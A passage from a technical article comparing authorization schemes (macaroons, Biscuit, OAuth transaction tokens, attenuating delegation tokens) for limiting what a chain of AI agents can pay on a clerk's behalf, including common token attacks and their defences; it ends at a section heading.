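In the payment chain, the bank would create the macaroon. It picks a secret root key K and a public identifier, computes a first tag T0 and gives the identifier and T0 to the clerk's device. The device adds the clerk's three limits, and the invoice agent later adds a fourth for B's payment:

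```
T0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
T1 = HMAC(T0, "payee is A, B or C")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "total paid <= 500000 cents")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "time < 2026-10-09 18:00 UTC+2")
T4 = HMAC(T3, "payee is B, amount = 145000 cents")
```

Each tag is the key for the next one. Whoever adds a caveat passes on the identifier, all the caveats and the newest tag, but not the earlier tags. The payment agent therefore receives four caveats and T4.

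To remove the last caveat, the payment agent would have to present T3. It can't derive T3 from T4, because an HMAC output doesn't reveal its key. Deleting a caveat from the middle also fails, since every later tag depends on it. The agent can easily add a caveat, because it holds T4 and can use it as the key for T5. But adding "amount <= 5000000 cents" would not give it more authority, because the bank requires every caveat to hold, including the older ones.

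When the order arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with T4. It then checks each caveat against the payment, using its own running total for the €5,000 limit.

The bank needs K to check the macaroon because the chain starts with K. Anyone else checking it would also need K, which would let them make a macaroon with any caveats. Birgisson and colleagues name this as the main disadvantage of macaroons compared with public-key credentials. The invoice agent can't tell whether the macaroon it received is genuine until the bank accepts or refuses an order, and the bank can't use the macaroon to convince an auditor.

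López-Alt's security proof covers attackers who pool their macaroons. An attack succeeds if it produces any valid macaroon that isn't an extension of one the attackers already hold, so removing a caveat counts as forgery. The one remaining gap, which no cryptography closes, is that the invoice agent still knows T3 and can remove the fourth caveat by handing T3 to the payment agent.

Passing on only the newest tag, as macaroons do, has an advantage over some signed designs. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes that each agent sign a narrower version of its token and send the earlier versions along as proof. On the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) objected that the broader parent tokens remain valid, and asked what would stop the last agent from replaying one to an agent further up the chain. The draft requires whoever invokes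 a tool to sign with the key named in the chain's last token, so a stolen parent is no use at the final check. But Madden was asking about the agents before that check, where macaroons would protect without any further rule because the earlier tags are not passed on.

### Conditions that somebody else has to confirm

Some limits depend on facts that the bank can't see, such as whether the clerk approved the request. Macaroons handle these limits with the *third-party caveat*, which Birgisson and colleagues regard as the design's main innovation. Suppose the company runs an approval service, and the clerk's device needs to make the bank require that service's consent.

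1. The device picks a fresh key C. It encrypts C, together with the condition "the clerk approved this envelope", so that only the approval service can read them.
2. It encrypts a second copy of C with the macaroon's current tag, then computes the next tag over both encrypted items.
3. The payment agent sends the first item to the approval service. The service decrypts it, asks the clerk, and uses C as the root key of a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, which might be valid for five minutes.
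4. The payment agent hashes the discharge's tag together with the main macaroon's tag and sends both macaroons to the bank.
5. The bank recomputes the main chain, which gives it the tag it needs to decrypt C, and checks the discharge with C.

The bank needs no prior arrangement with the approval service and doesn't have to know who runs it. The hashing in step 4 ties the discharge to one macaroon. Without that hashing, a fraudulent website that tricked the payment agent into sending it a discharge could use the discharge with its own macaroon.

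### Biscuit

Birgisson and colleagues also sketched a public-key version, in which each holder creates a new key pair and passes the private key to the next holder. They expected it to be too slow, because creating a 1,024-bit key for RSA, an older signature scheme, took 54 milliseconds on their server. Speed is now much less of a problem, because an Ed25519 key pair takes about as long to create as a signature.

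*Biscuit*, a token format that now belongs to the open-source Eclipse Foundation, works in much this way. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), from the French hosting company where the format originated, describes an earlier design that merged all the signatures into one. The later specification, Eclipse Biscuit's *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, replaces this with a chain. Write *sk* for a private key and *pk* for the matching public key. The issuer's own pair is *sk*<sub>0</sub> and *pk*<sub>0</sub>. To create a token, the issuer generates a random pair *sk*<sub>1</sub>, *pk*<sub>1</sub> and signs the first block of data together with the new public key:

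*sig*<sub>0</sub> = sign(*sk*<sub>0</sub>, *data*<sub>0</sub> + *alg*<sub>1</sub> + *pk*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *alg*<sub>1</sub> names the signature algorithm of the new key. The token contains the data, *pk*<sub>1</sub>, the signature and the private key *sk*<sub>1</sub>. To add a restriction, a holder generates a new key pair, *pk*<sub>2</sub> and *sk*<sub>2</sub>, signs the new block and *pk*<sub>2</sub> with *sk*<sub>1</sub>, and replaces *sk*<sub>1</sub> in the token with *sk*<sub>2</sub>. Like the last tag of a macaroon, the private key at the end lets the next holder add a block but not remove one. A holder can also *seal* the token so that nobody can add anything, by signing the last block with the last private key and discarding that key.

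Any program with *pk*<sub>0</sub> can check the whole chain, so the invoice agent could verify the clerk's limits before acting on them. The auditor could also check the chain, but would learn less than from ordinary signatures because only the first signature comes from a lasting key. Random one-time keys sign the later blocks, so the auditor could tell that some holder added a restriction, but not which holder. Biscuit allows a block to include an extra signature from a known key when its origin matters.

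The format also changes how people write restrictions. Clever Cloud found macaroon caveats awkward because each one is a string of bytes for which every developer has to invent an encoding and a test. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language of facts and rules. The clerk's limits could look like this, with 18:00 in Amsterdam written as 16:00 in universal time:

```
First block
  right("A", "pay"); right("B", "pay"); right("C", "pay");
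  check if new_total($t), $t <= 500000;
  check if time($now), $now < 2026-10-09T16:00:00Z;

Block added by the invoice agent
  check if payee("B"), amount(145000);
```

The bank supplies facts about the current order, such as the payee, the amount, the time and the account total after payment. An order for €2,300 fails because the last check requires an amount of 145,000 cents (€1,450).

Adding a caveat to a macaroon can only restrict it. A Biscuit block can also contain facts, so a dishonest planning agent could add `right("D", "pay")` with a valid signature. By default, D gains no rights from this because Biscuit's scoping rules limit the bank's own rules to facts from the first block and facts the bank supplied. The bank can also tell a rule to trust facts from blocks signed by a particular outside key, but if the rule trusts the wrong key, a holder could widen the token. The protection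 therefore depends on the bank's configuration as well as on the signatures.

Eclipse Biscuit's software library, *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* (2019), comes with an example in which a token grows from 249 to 385 bytes when its holder adds one restriction. Of the 136 extra bytes, 96 are a new public key and signature. The library offers the conventional signature schemes Ed25519 and ECDSA. With ML-DSA-44, the key and signature would take 3,732 bytes for each restriction, which would defeat the aim of fitting the token into a browser cookie. Biscuit is still in active development, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* page lists a release in June 2025 and a progress review in July 2026.

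### When a MAC is the better choice

A MAC is the better choice when one organisation issues the directives, runs the only service that checks them and handles many calls. Nobody else needs proof of who issued a directive, and the organisation can keep the key in one place. Checking a macaroon with four caveats takes five HMAC computations. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 checks a second would occupy about 13% of one 2.5 GHz processor core. A Biscuit token with four added blocks needs five signature checks, and the same load would occupy more than five cores. Both figures are lower on newer processors, but the ratio between them is still large.

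The cryptography may not be the slow part. Birgisson and colleagues found that handling the data structures took the most time in their Python version, where one HMAC took 13.7 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took 96.3. In a test application for sharing images, checking a macaroon with four caveats added 0.47 milliseconds to each request. That was fast enough to give an image editor a new macaroon for each picture, valid for a few seconds. A typical web login token might have given the editor access to the user's whole collection for an hour.

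When Madden suggested plain HMAC macaroons to Niyikiza, he also asked whether the tokens would cross organisational boundaries. I think that is the right question. The clerk's payment does cross one, since the company and the bank are separate firms that may end up arguing over money. The agents in between also ought to check the limits before they act. The clerk's envelope should therefore have a signature, though the bank can still use MACs among its own systems once it has verified that signature. Macaroons also have practical drawbacks. Madden (2024), who admires the format, notes in his slides *Macaroons* that it has no standard and that its main software library is quirky and liked by few people.

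### Errors that void either protection

Even the right choice of tool fails if the surrounding software misuses it.

The simplest mistake is to leave a field unsigned. If a directive protects the payee and the amount but keeps the currency in an outer message, an intermediary can change €1,450 to £1,450 without invalidating the signature. Macaroons contain one such field by design. A third-party caveat can include the address of the service that issues the discharge, and the tag doesn't cover this address because addresses change. An attacker who edits it can't forge a discharge without the key C, but could send a user to a fake login page and collect the password. Encryption alone doesn't protect an unsigned field, since some ciphers let an attacker alter the plaintext without reading it. López-Alt's proofs showed that the encrypted part of a third-party caveat needs a cipher that detects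 changes.

A more surprising failure occurs when the bank checks a token with whatever algorithm the token specifies. A JWT names its algorithm in its header, and *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) describes two attacks on this header. In the first, the attacker changes the algorithm to "none" and removes the signature, and a library that trusts the header accepts the token as valid. In the second, called *algorithm confusion*, the bank expects an RSA signature and holds the planning agent's public key. The attacker changes the header to HMAC-SHA-256, writes any directive it likes and computes a MAC with the public key as the secret, which anyone can do because the key is public. A library that trusts the header then uses the same public key to check the MAC, finds that it matches and accepts the forged directive.

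The bank can prevent this by choosing one algorithm for each key in advance and refusing all others. Asor's draft helps by requiring names that fully specify the algorithm, such as "Ed25519" in place of an older name that covered two curves. PASETO, another token format, has a version tag that fixes the algorithms, although its IETF draft (2022) was due to expire that November.

Ambiguous parsing lets one valid tag stand for two directives. Suppose a program joins the invoice number and the amount in euros before computing the tag. Invoice 77 for €1,450 becomes "771450", and so does invoice 7 for €71,450. An attacker can move the boundary between the two fields without changing the tag. Recording the length of each field prevents this. Biscuit's older specification had a mild form of the problem because it placed an optional 64-byte external signature straight after a block's data, with no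 length or marker between them. This would have been difficult to exploit because those 64 bytes would also have had to be valid data. The code of Eclipse Biscuit's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* now has a mode that refuses blocks with external signatures unless they have the expected version number.

Re-encoding can break the signatures on a Biscuit token, just as it breaks those on JSON, so the software keeps the original bytes, according to *Auth.Biscuit.Token*, the Haskell documentation for Biscuit on Hackage. Asor's draft is stricter and requires programs to reject any token whose bytes are not exactly in canonical form, regardless of how the token labels itself.

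The last error is to use one key for several purposes. If the bank protects both login cookies and payment orders with the same MAC key, a customer might register a user name that reads like a payment order and receive a valid tag for it. A subtler version can occur with macaroons, because a service that checks a discharge learns the key C. If the clerk's device puts the same C into macaroons for the bank and for an invoice archive, the archive can forge the clerk's approval for any of the bank's macaroons it obtains. Birgisson and colleagues therefore advise using a fresh key for each third-party caveat. A device without a good source of randomness can derive this key by computing an HMAC of a new number with the macaroon's current tag as the key.

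## Issuing directives through a central token service

The invoice agent has to rewrite the clerk's directive, so somebody has to vouch for the new version. One solution is to have a single trusted service do all the signing. Agents get a token from the service, pass it along, and go back to the service when the token's contents have to change. The alternative is for each agent to derive a narrower token offline, which doesn't require such a service.

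### Earlier actors in OAuth Token Exchange

OAuth is the web's usual framework for letting one program act for a user at another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), lets a program send the token it holds to an authorization server and receive a new one for its next call. The new token can contain an "act" claim, which identifies the program now acting for the user. Programs that acted earlier are nested inside it:

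```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

If the payment agent edits this list, the server's signature no longer verifies. However, the earlier actors are listed only for information and don't restrict anything. RFC 8693 requires the receiver to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, here the payment agent. If the company lets the invoice agent approve invoices only up to €1,000, the entry "invoice-agent" doesn't include that limit, and a bank that refused B's €1,450 because of an earlier actor would violate the RFC.

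The list can also be false even though the signature is valid, because the earlier agents don't sign their own entries. A program may send two tokens in one exchange, one for the user and one for the actor, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that both belong to the same request. The payment agent could splice the clerk's equipment approval together with an actor token from the weekly invoice run, and a server that skips this check would sign a record of a delegation that never happened. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no interoperable rules for extending and validating a delegation path, and proposes six profiles to supply them.

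### A token for one transaction

A *transaction token* is a short-lived signed JWT that describes one request and accompanies it through an organisation's internal systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) builds on token exchange but fixes the details of the request as well as the user's identity. The draft is further along than most drafts in this field. The IETF's OAuth working group held its last call for comments on version 08 in the spring, and version 11 followed on 30 July. On 21 August, the document tracker listed the draft as having the group's consensus and awaiting a write-up, with submission to the IETF's steering group planned for December.

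The token is valid within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under the same security policies. Suppose the planning agent is an outside vendor's product, while the invoice and payment agents run inside the company's trust domain. The clerk's request would then travel as follows:

1. The planning agent calls the company's entry point with an ordinary OAuth access token and the envelope that the clerk signed.
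2. The entry point sends the access token to the transaction token service, together with the name of the trust domain and the scope it wants. It can add details of the request, such as the limits, and circumstances such as the sender's network address.
3. The service and the entry point authenticate each other. The service validates the access token, decides what the new token will contain and signs it.
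4. The entry point calls the invoice agent and sends the new token in a separate "Txn-Token" header.
5. Each program checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, and forwards the same token unchanged with its own calls.

The token's contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iat": 1791551520,
  "exp": 1791551820,
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "weekly-invoices-0412",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
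  "req_wl": "entry.company.example",
  "scope": "pay.invoices",
  "rctx": { "authn": "fpt" },
  "tctx": {
    "payees": ["A", "B", "C"],
    "invoices_from": "2026-10-05",
    "invoices_to": "2026-10-11",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max_total_cents": 500000,
    "pay_before": "2026-10-09T16:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The first two numbers are the times of issue and expiry, 15:12 and 15:17 Amsterdam time. Tulshibagwale and colleagues expect lifetimes of minutes or less. The "aud" field identifies the trust domain, and no program may accept the token outside it. The "txn" field identifies the transaction, "req_wl" identifies the program that requested the token, and "rctx" describes the circumstances, here a fingerprint login. The clerk's limits are in "tctx", the transaction context, which stays the same while the token is in use.

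The service decides what "tctx" contains and can copy, change or add to what the entry point sent. It should verify the clerk's signature on the envelope and take the limits from the envelope, because a compromised entry point could otherwise request €50,000 and receive a genuine token for it. The draft's rule against granting a wider scope than the incoming token allows wouldn't prevent this, because the scope "pay.invoices" is the same for €5,000 and €50,000.

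### Which alterations the signature exposes

Suppose the payment agent is compromised and holds this token.

| Alteration | Exposed by the signature? | What else would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit in the token to €50,000 | Yes | |
| Add supplier D to the token, or move the deadline to midnight | Yes | |
| Raise B's payment order from €1,450 to €2,300 | No | A token that contains B's amount |
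| Change B's account number in the order | No | A token that contains the account number |
| Attach another department's unexpired token | No | Comparing the transaction and user with the order |
| Send B's order twice | No | A record of executed payments |

The signature covers the token but not the order sent with it, so somebody has to write code that compares the two. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave the method to each organisation. The comparison can detect changes only to details that the token specifies. The service issued this token before the invoice agent had read any invoices, so the token can't contain the €1,450. To protect that amount, the invoice agent has to request a new token from the service.

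### Reuse by a compromised agent

Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that a transaction token isn't resistant to replay. The basic format doesn't tie the token to the program presenting it, and "aud" covers the whole trust domain instead of one recipient. The invoice agent only needs to read invoices and list payments, but the token it receives has the scope "pay.invoices". An attacker who controls that agent can skip the payment agent and send their own order, such as €5,000 to A, to the company's bank connection. The token's signature is valid, A is a permitted payee and the total is within the limit.

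The company can make this harder by giving the invoice agent a token that permits only reading. The bank connection should also check who is calling, since the draft forbids programs from using a transaction token as proof of their own identity. A connection that accepts orders only from the payment agent would refuse the invoice agent's order, though this wouldn't help if the payment agent were compromised. Requiring proof of possession of a key would similarly limit the use of stolen tokens.

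A receiver can guard against replay by remembering each "txn" value until the token expires and refusing to accept it a second time. Tulshibagwale and colleagues call this very strong protection but admit that it isn't always feasible, for example when several copies of a program run without shared memory. It also doesn't suit the clerk's request, because the payments to A, B and C belong to one transaction and a strict check would accept only the first. The company would do better to put a separate payment number in each token and have the bank connection track those numbers.

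### Replacing a token

Replacement is an awkward part of the design. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that it could negate the main purpose of transaction tokens, which is to keep the context fixed. They removed the section on replacement tokens after version 06, but version 11 still contains rules for a service that allows them. Before it gives the invoice agent a token for B's payment, the service has to establish that:

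- the old token is genuine and hasn't expired
- company policy lets the invoice agent have the new one
- the transaction, the user and the trust domain stay the same
- no changed value permits more than before
- the new token preserves the record of which programs requested the earlier ones.

The fourth check is easy for a single number, since reducing the limit from 500,000 cents to 145,000 is clearly a restriction. The rules also allow the service to add values, and whether an added value restricts the directive depends on its meaning. Adding "Payee: B" narrows the directive, but adding "bank fees not counted" widens it. Macaroons avoid this problem because additions can only restrict them, but here the service needs a rule for each field.

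Checking each replacement only against its predecessor isn't enough either. The payment agent could use the same original to request a €5,000 token for each of the three suppliers. Each token is narrower than the original because it names one payee instead of three, but together they permit €15,000. The service has to subtract what it has already allocated, or the bank connection has to keep a running total for the whole transaction.

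A replacement may last longer than the token it replaces, so an agent could prolong its authority by renewing repeatedly. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements where possible. The clerk's 18:00 deadline is safer in "tctx", where renewal can't extend it, than in the expiry time.

A token can also expire too soon, while an agent is waiting. The service isn't allowed to replace an expired token, so if a manager takes ten minutes to approve B's payment, the payment agent has to start again. It could present the original access token, if that is still available, or begin an internal transaction. For an internal transaction, the draft lets the agent describe the user in a JWT that it signed itself, or even in unsigned JSON. The service must still authenticate the agent, and it must refuse if it can't determine the permitted scope from a trusted source. But company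 policy decides which agents may request tokens in the clerk's name. A lax policy would let a compromised payment agent write the details of its own authorization and have the service sign them.

### A new token at each agent

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) makes token replacement a routine step. An agent that receives a transaction token should ask the service for a replacement that records its involvement before calling another program. Version 02, dated 22 May, is an individual draft, and the design is still changing. An April version by Raut used new "actor" and "principal" fields, while version 02 keeps the existing "act" and "sub" fields and adds "agentic_ctx" for information about the chain.

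Suppose the company gives the outside planning agent a low assurance level and its own agents a high one. The tokens would change like this:

| Field | First token | Invoice agent's replacement | Payment agent's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| "act" | Planning agent | Planning agent | Planning agent |
| Originator | Planning agent | Planning agent | Planning agent |
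| Current actor | Planning agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
| Hop count | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest assurance level | Low | Low | Low |

The assurance level is optional and cannot rise along the chain. This prevents what Raut calls identity laundering, where an untrusted agent gets a request accepted by sending it through a trusted one. For example, the bank connection could require human approval for any payment that a low-assurance agent started. The service also refuses replacements beyond a maximum hop count, which stops agents from calling one another in an endless loop.

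These records are complete only if agents replace the token at every hop. Raut requires this only where the organisation uses chain information, such as the hop count, in its decisions. Elsewhere, an agent can pass on the token it received, so the hop count is only a minimum.

Raut also changes the meaning of the outermost "act" entry. In the older RFC 8693, it identifies the current actor, but in Raut it always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token. Software that follows RFC 8693 would therefore attribute the payment agent's call to the planning agent.

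The extension records who handled the directive more than it limits what each agent can do. It lets the service narrow the scope but leaves "tctx" under the rules of the main draft, so B's €1,450 gets no extra protection. The two drafts also need reconciling, because Raut relies on the replacement procedure that Tulshibagwale and colleagues have since cut back. In version 11, they tell programs to forward the token unchanged.

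### Crossing into the bank

The bank is outside the company's trust domain, so it can't accept the payment agent's transaction token. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, provide a general method for crossing such a boundary. The tracker showed version 17 by Schwenkschuster and colleagues in the RFC Editor's queue on 21 August, the last stage before publication as a Proposed Standard. A separate individual draft adapts the method to transaction tokens. In this adaptation, Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, set out the following exchange:

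1. The payment agent sends its transaction token to the company's authorization server and specifies the bank's authorization server as the destination.
2. The company's server authenticates the agent, validates the token and checks that the company has a trust agreement with the bank. It then signs a *grant*, a short-lived JWT addressed only to the bank's server.
3. The payment agent presents the grant to the bank's server, which verifies it and returns an access token.
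4. The agent sends the payment order to the bank with that access token.

The transaction token never leaves the company. The grant can't have a wider scope than the transaction token, and the bank's access token can't have a wider scope than the grant. Fletcher and colleagues require the bank's server to accept each grant only once, and they recommend that grants expire within 60 seconds.

The payment limits could easily get lost on the way to the bank. The company's server may include selected claims from the transaction token in the grant, but the rules on what to select cover the scope, the circumstances of the request, the internal call chain and identity details. They don't mention "tctx", which contains the payees and amounts. Nothing forbids including these, and Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a financial institution passing a $10,000 transaction limit to a payment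 gateway. But the company and the bank have to agree to include them. Otherwise, the bank may learn that the agent can pay invoices without learning that B is owed €1,450.

Even if the grant includes the amount, the bank's server still has to pass it on to the system that executes the payment, for example by copying it into the access token. Both sides also have to agree on the units, since a mix-up between cents and euros could happen here just as in AP2.

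A thief who steals a transaction token inside the company could also gain access to the bank. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that the company's server check whether the program presenting a token is authorized to use it, but acknowledge that some deployments may not have such a policy. Authentication stops an unknown program from using a stolen token, but not a compromised payment agent, because the agent can prove its own identity.

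If the bank forwards the payment to a clearing house, the two can repeat the procedure, but the clearing house then relies on the bank's signature and has no direct link to the company. The grant includes the company's transaction identifier, but the organisations involved decide whether the bank keeps it in later tokens. An auditor can therefore follow the payment from end to end only if their agreements require the bank to keep the identifier.

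### Control against dependence on one service

The main advantage of a central service is that the company can control directives from one place. If it discovers that the payment agent is compromised, it changes one policy and the service stops issuing tokens to that agent. It can also tighten a payment limit without updating every agent. The agents don't need keys for signing directives, which partly answers the objection from Lun and colleagues that agent software tends to leak its secrets. They still need credentials to authenticate themselves to the service.

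This control takes effect when the service issues a token. Programs verify tokens without contacting the service. Unless the receiver also checks for revocation, a token issued at 15:12 therefore remains valid until 15:17, even if the company blocks the agent at 15:13. The service itself isn't required to check whether an access token it receives has been revoked. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay between blocking an agent and its tokens expiring, but agents must return to the service more often.

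The basic design needs only one call to the service for the clerk's request. Protecting each payment separately takes seven: one for the initial token, three for the invoice agent's replacement tokens and three for the payment agent's. Getting a grant and an access token for each payment adds six requests to the two authorization servers, for a total of 13. If each takes 20 milliseconds, they add only about a quarter of a second.

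An outage matters more, because while the service is down, no new transaction can start and no agent can get a replacement token. Tokens already in use expire within minutes, and the service can't replace expired tokens, so unfinished transactions have to start again once it returns. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the required single logical service to run as several instances for reliability and speed. Every instance needs to be able to sign, so the company has to protect either more copies of the key or another shared system that holds it. An attacker who can edit the agents' configuration could also cause an outage by removing instances from it.

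The worst case is theft of the signing key. The thief can create tokens for any user, payee and amount, and every program in the company will accept them as genuine. The company's authorization server would also accept them and could sign a real grant for the bank, so only the trust agreement and the bank's own limits could block a fraudulent payment. Replacing the key stops new forgeries once every program has stopped trusting the old one. The company can find earlier forgeries by comparing the tokens its programs received with the service's log of issued tokens, but the bank may have paid by then.

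The clerk's signature offers some protection against this. If the bank receives the signed envelope with the order and checks the order against it, someone with only the service's key can't raise the €5,000 limit or add supplier D. They could still misuse authority the clerk granted, for example by paying A for an invoice that doesn't exist. The bank also has to know the clerk's public key, or trust somebody to vouch for it, which is more work than trusting one company server.

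## Letting each agent derive a narrower directive

A bank that trusts one public key can check directives that the owner of that key never saw. The first token, the root, contains the public key of the agent that may use it. That agent writes a narrower token, includes the next agent's public key in it and signs it with its own private key. The agent at the end of the chain presents all the tokens to the bank. The bank checks the root with the key it trusts and each later token with the key in the one before it, so it needs no server or directory of agents.

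With a central service, getting separate tokens for three payments to the bank took 13 requests. Here the planning agent makes one request, for the root, and the agents derive everything else on their own machines. If the issuer goes down, new tasks have to wait, but tasks already under way can continue.

Two Internet-Drafts specify this design for AI agents, and both authors have a commercial interest in it. Niyikiza, whose version 01 is dated 15 June 2026, works for Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation. Asor, whose version 01 followed in September, works for Attenu and offers a software library called attenu-guard with the draft. Niyikiza calls the tokens Attenuating Authorization Tokens, and Asor calls the whole structure an Agent Delegation Chain. The drafts share several field names, and Asor wants them to converge. The IETF has endorsed neither. In July, the Internet-Draft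 *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counted several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation.

The idea is much older than AI agents. SPKI/SDSI, a certificate scheme that Ellison, Frantz and colleagues described in RFC 2693 in 1999, already treated keys as the parties that hold and pass on authority. An SPKI certificate states who issued it, which key receives the authority, whether that key may delegate, what the authority covers and when it is valid. Two certificates combine into one by a rule called reduction:

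⟨*K*<sub>0</sub>, *K*<sub>1</sub>, yes, *A*<sub>1</sub>, *V*<sub>1</sub>⟩ + ⟨*K*<sub>1</sub>, *K*<sub>2</sub>, *d*, *A*<sub>2</sub>, *V*<sub>2</sub>⟩ → ⟨*K*<sub>0</sub>, *K*<sub>2</sub>, *d*, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *V*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>2</sub>⟩

The result covers only what both certificates allow, and only while both are valid. The key *K*<sub>1</sub> appears twice because the key that receives authority in the first certificate must be the one that issues the second. When Madden pointed to SPKI on the OAuth mailing list, Niyikiza acknowledged the overlap and promised to reflect it in the draft.

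### A chain of three tokens

Suppose the company's authorization server issues a root token to the planning agent, which derives a child token for the invoice agent. The invoice agent then derives a grandchild token for the payment agent. A token can't hold a running total of what its holder has spent, so this example limits each payment instead of the total.

| | Root | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
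| Signed by | Authorization server | Planning agent | Invoice agent |
| Key named in the token | Planning agent's | Invoice agent's | Payment agent's |
| Operations | payments.* | payments.create | payments.create |
| Maximum per payment | €5,000 | €2,000 | €1,200 |
| Payees | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| Expires | 18:00 | 17:00 | 16:30 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth limit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parent hash | None | Digest of the root | Digest of the child |

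In Asor's format, the main fields of the child look like this, with 17:00 in Amsterdam written as a Unix time:

```
{
  "exp": 1791558000,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 3,
  "par_hash": "<digest of the root>",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<thumbprint of the invoice agent's key>" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agent_delegation",
    "scopes": ["payments.create"],
    "constraints": [
      { "key": "amount_cents", "max": 200000 },
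      { "key": "payee", "one_of": ["A", "B"] }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The thumbprint is a hash of the public key. Niyikiza's tokens contain the key itself.

Niyikiza's format can't express the root's "payments.*" because it compares operation names as exact strings. The authorization server would have to list "payments.create" and every other permitted operation, each with its own limits on the arguments.

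### What the bank checks

Niyikiza sets out six invariants. The first five govern each step from parent to child, and the sixth applies to whoever presents the last token.

| Invariant | What must hold |
|---|---|
| I1, delegation authority | The key that signed the child is the key its parent names |
| I2, depth | The child's depth is its parent's plus one and within the parent's limit, and the child doesn't raise that limit |
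| I3, lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent and was issued no earlier |
| I4, capability | The child permits no call that its parent forbids |
| I5, linkage | The child contains the SHA-256 digest of its parent |
| I6, possession | The presenter signs the call with the private key that matches the key in the last token |

I4 does the narrowing. Write *C*(*T*) for the set of all calls that token *T* permits, where a call is an operation together with its arguments. I4 requires *C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent) at every step, so

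*C*(grandchild) ⊆ *C*(child) ⊆ *C*(root).

Once the bank has checked that each directive grants no more than the one it was derived from, it can compare the payment order with the grandchild directive alone. If it skips that check, the chain of signatures won't stop an agent from granting more authority than it received.

Niyikiza described the narrowing as "cryptographically enforced" in the March version of the abstract, but attributed enforcement to the verification algorithm in the June version. The newer wording is more accurate because an agent with a signing key can sign any limit, and only comparing the two tokens reveals that the child's limit is wider than its parent's.

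The digest for I5 covers the parent's header and contents exactly as the signer encoded them. Because those contents include the digest of the preceding token, the grandchild's signature indirectly covers the text of the whole chain.

Asor's eight-step procedure covers signatures, parent hashes, depth, narrowing, expiry, possession, revocation and finally the requested action. Its depth limit works differently from Niyikiza's, although both drafts number tokens from zero. Niyikiza allows a depth equal to the limit, so a limit of 3 permits four tokens, and the payment agent could derive one more. Asor requires the last token's number to be below the limit, so the same value permits only three, and the chain in the example is already full. A company that moves its settings from one format to the other would change how far its agents can delegate.

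Asor also doesn't enforce a lowered depth limit. Suppose the planning agent writes a limit of 2 into the child to stop the invoice agent from delegating further. The narrowing rules allow a child to lower the limit, but the depth check compares the length of the chain only with the limit in the root. The invoice agent can therefore copy the 2 into a grandchild, and the bank will still accept it. Niyikiza avoids this by checking each child against its own parent's limit.

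### Four attacks on the chain

Each of these attacks passes most of the checks, and a different property of the chain exposes it.

| Attack | Checks it passes | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent edits the payee in its token from A to B | Parent hash, depth, narrowing | Signature |
| The invoice agent signs a grandchild with a limit of €20,000 | Signature, parent hash, depth | Narrowing of the amount |
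| The payment agent presents its token with a broader parent | Signature, depth, narrowing | Parent hash |
| The invoice agent signs a grandchild without a payee constraint | Signature, parent hash, depth | Narrowing, which treats a missing constraint as a wider one |

In the first attack, the child allows the new payee, so the narrowing check passes. The invoice agent's signature fails to verify because it covers the old text.

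In the second attack, the invoice agent uses its legitimate key to sign a grandchild directive for €20,000. The agent is allowed to sign grandchild directives and the signature is valid, so the bank has to notice that the amount exceeds the €2,000 in the child directive.

The third attack is splicing. The invoice agent also holds a token for the clerk's €40,000 equipment purchase. The payment agent presents its €1,200 token as if it were derived from the equipment token. Both the real and the false parent token name the invoice agent's key, so the signature verifies, and a €1,200 payment to A is within the limits of both. Only the parent hash differs. The swap wouldn't let the payment agent spend more than €1,200, since the last token sets the limit. But it would record the payment under the wrong approval, and it would let the payment go through even if the company had revoked the token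 for the weekly invoices.

The hash does not stop an invoice agent from choosing the wrong parent token from the start. The agent holds both tokens, so it can derive the weekly payment from the equipment token, and the resulting chain is valid.

The two drafts handle the fourth attack differently. Asor treats a missing constraint as no limit, so a child that drops one is wider than its parent. Niyikiza requires the child to constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent, so it can't add any either. This follows from what Niyikiza calls closed-world mode. Once a token constrains any argument of an operation, the bank must refuse a call unless its arguments are exactly the ones the token constrains. A grandchild without a payee constraint would therefore permit only payments that name no payee, which the child forbids.

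Closed-world mode rejects extra arguments that nobody thought to restrict, but the issuer has to anticipate which arguments later agents will need. If the root constrains only the amount and payee, the invoice agent can't later tie a payment to invoice 77, because "invoice" would be a new argument. The issuer can allow this by including "invoice" in the root with a wildcard constraint, which permits any value and lets later agents narrow it. In Asor's format, the invoice agent could add the constraint itself.

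### Whose key signed the child

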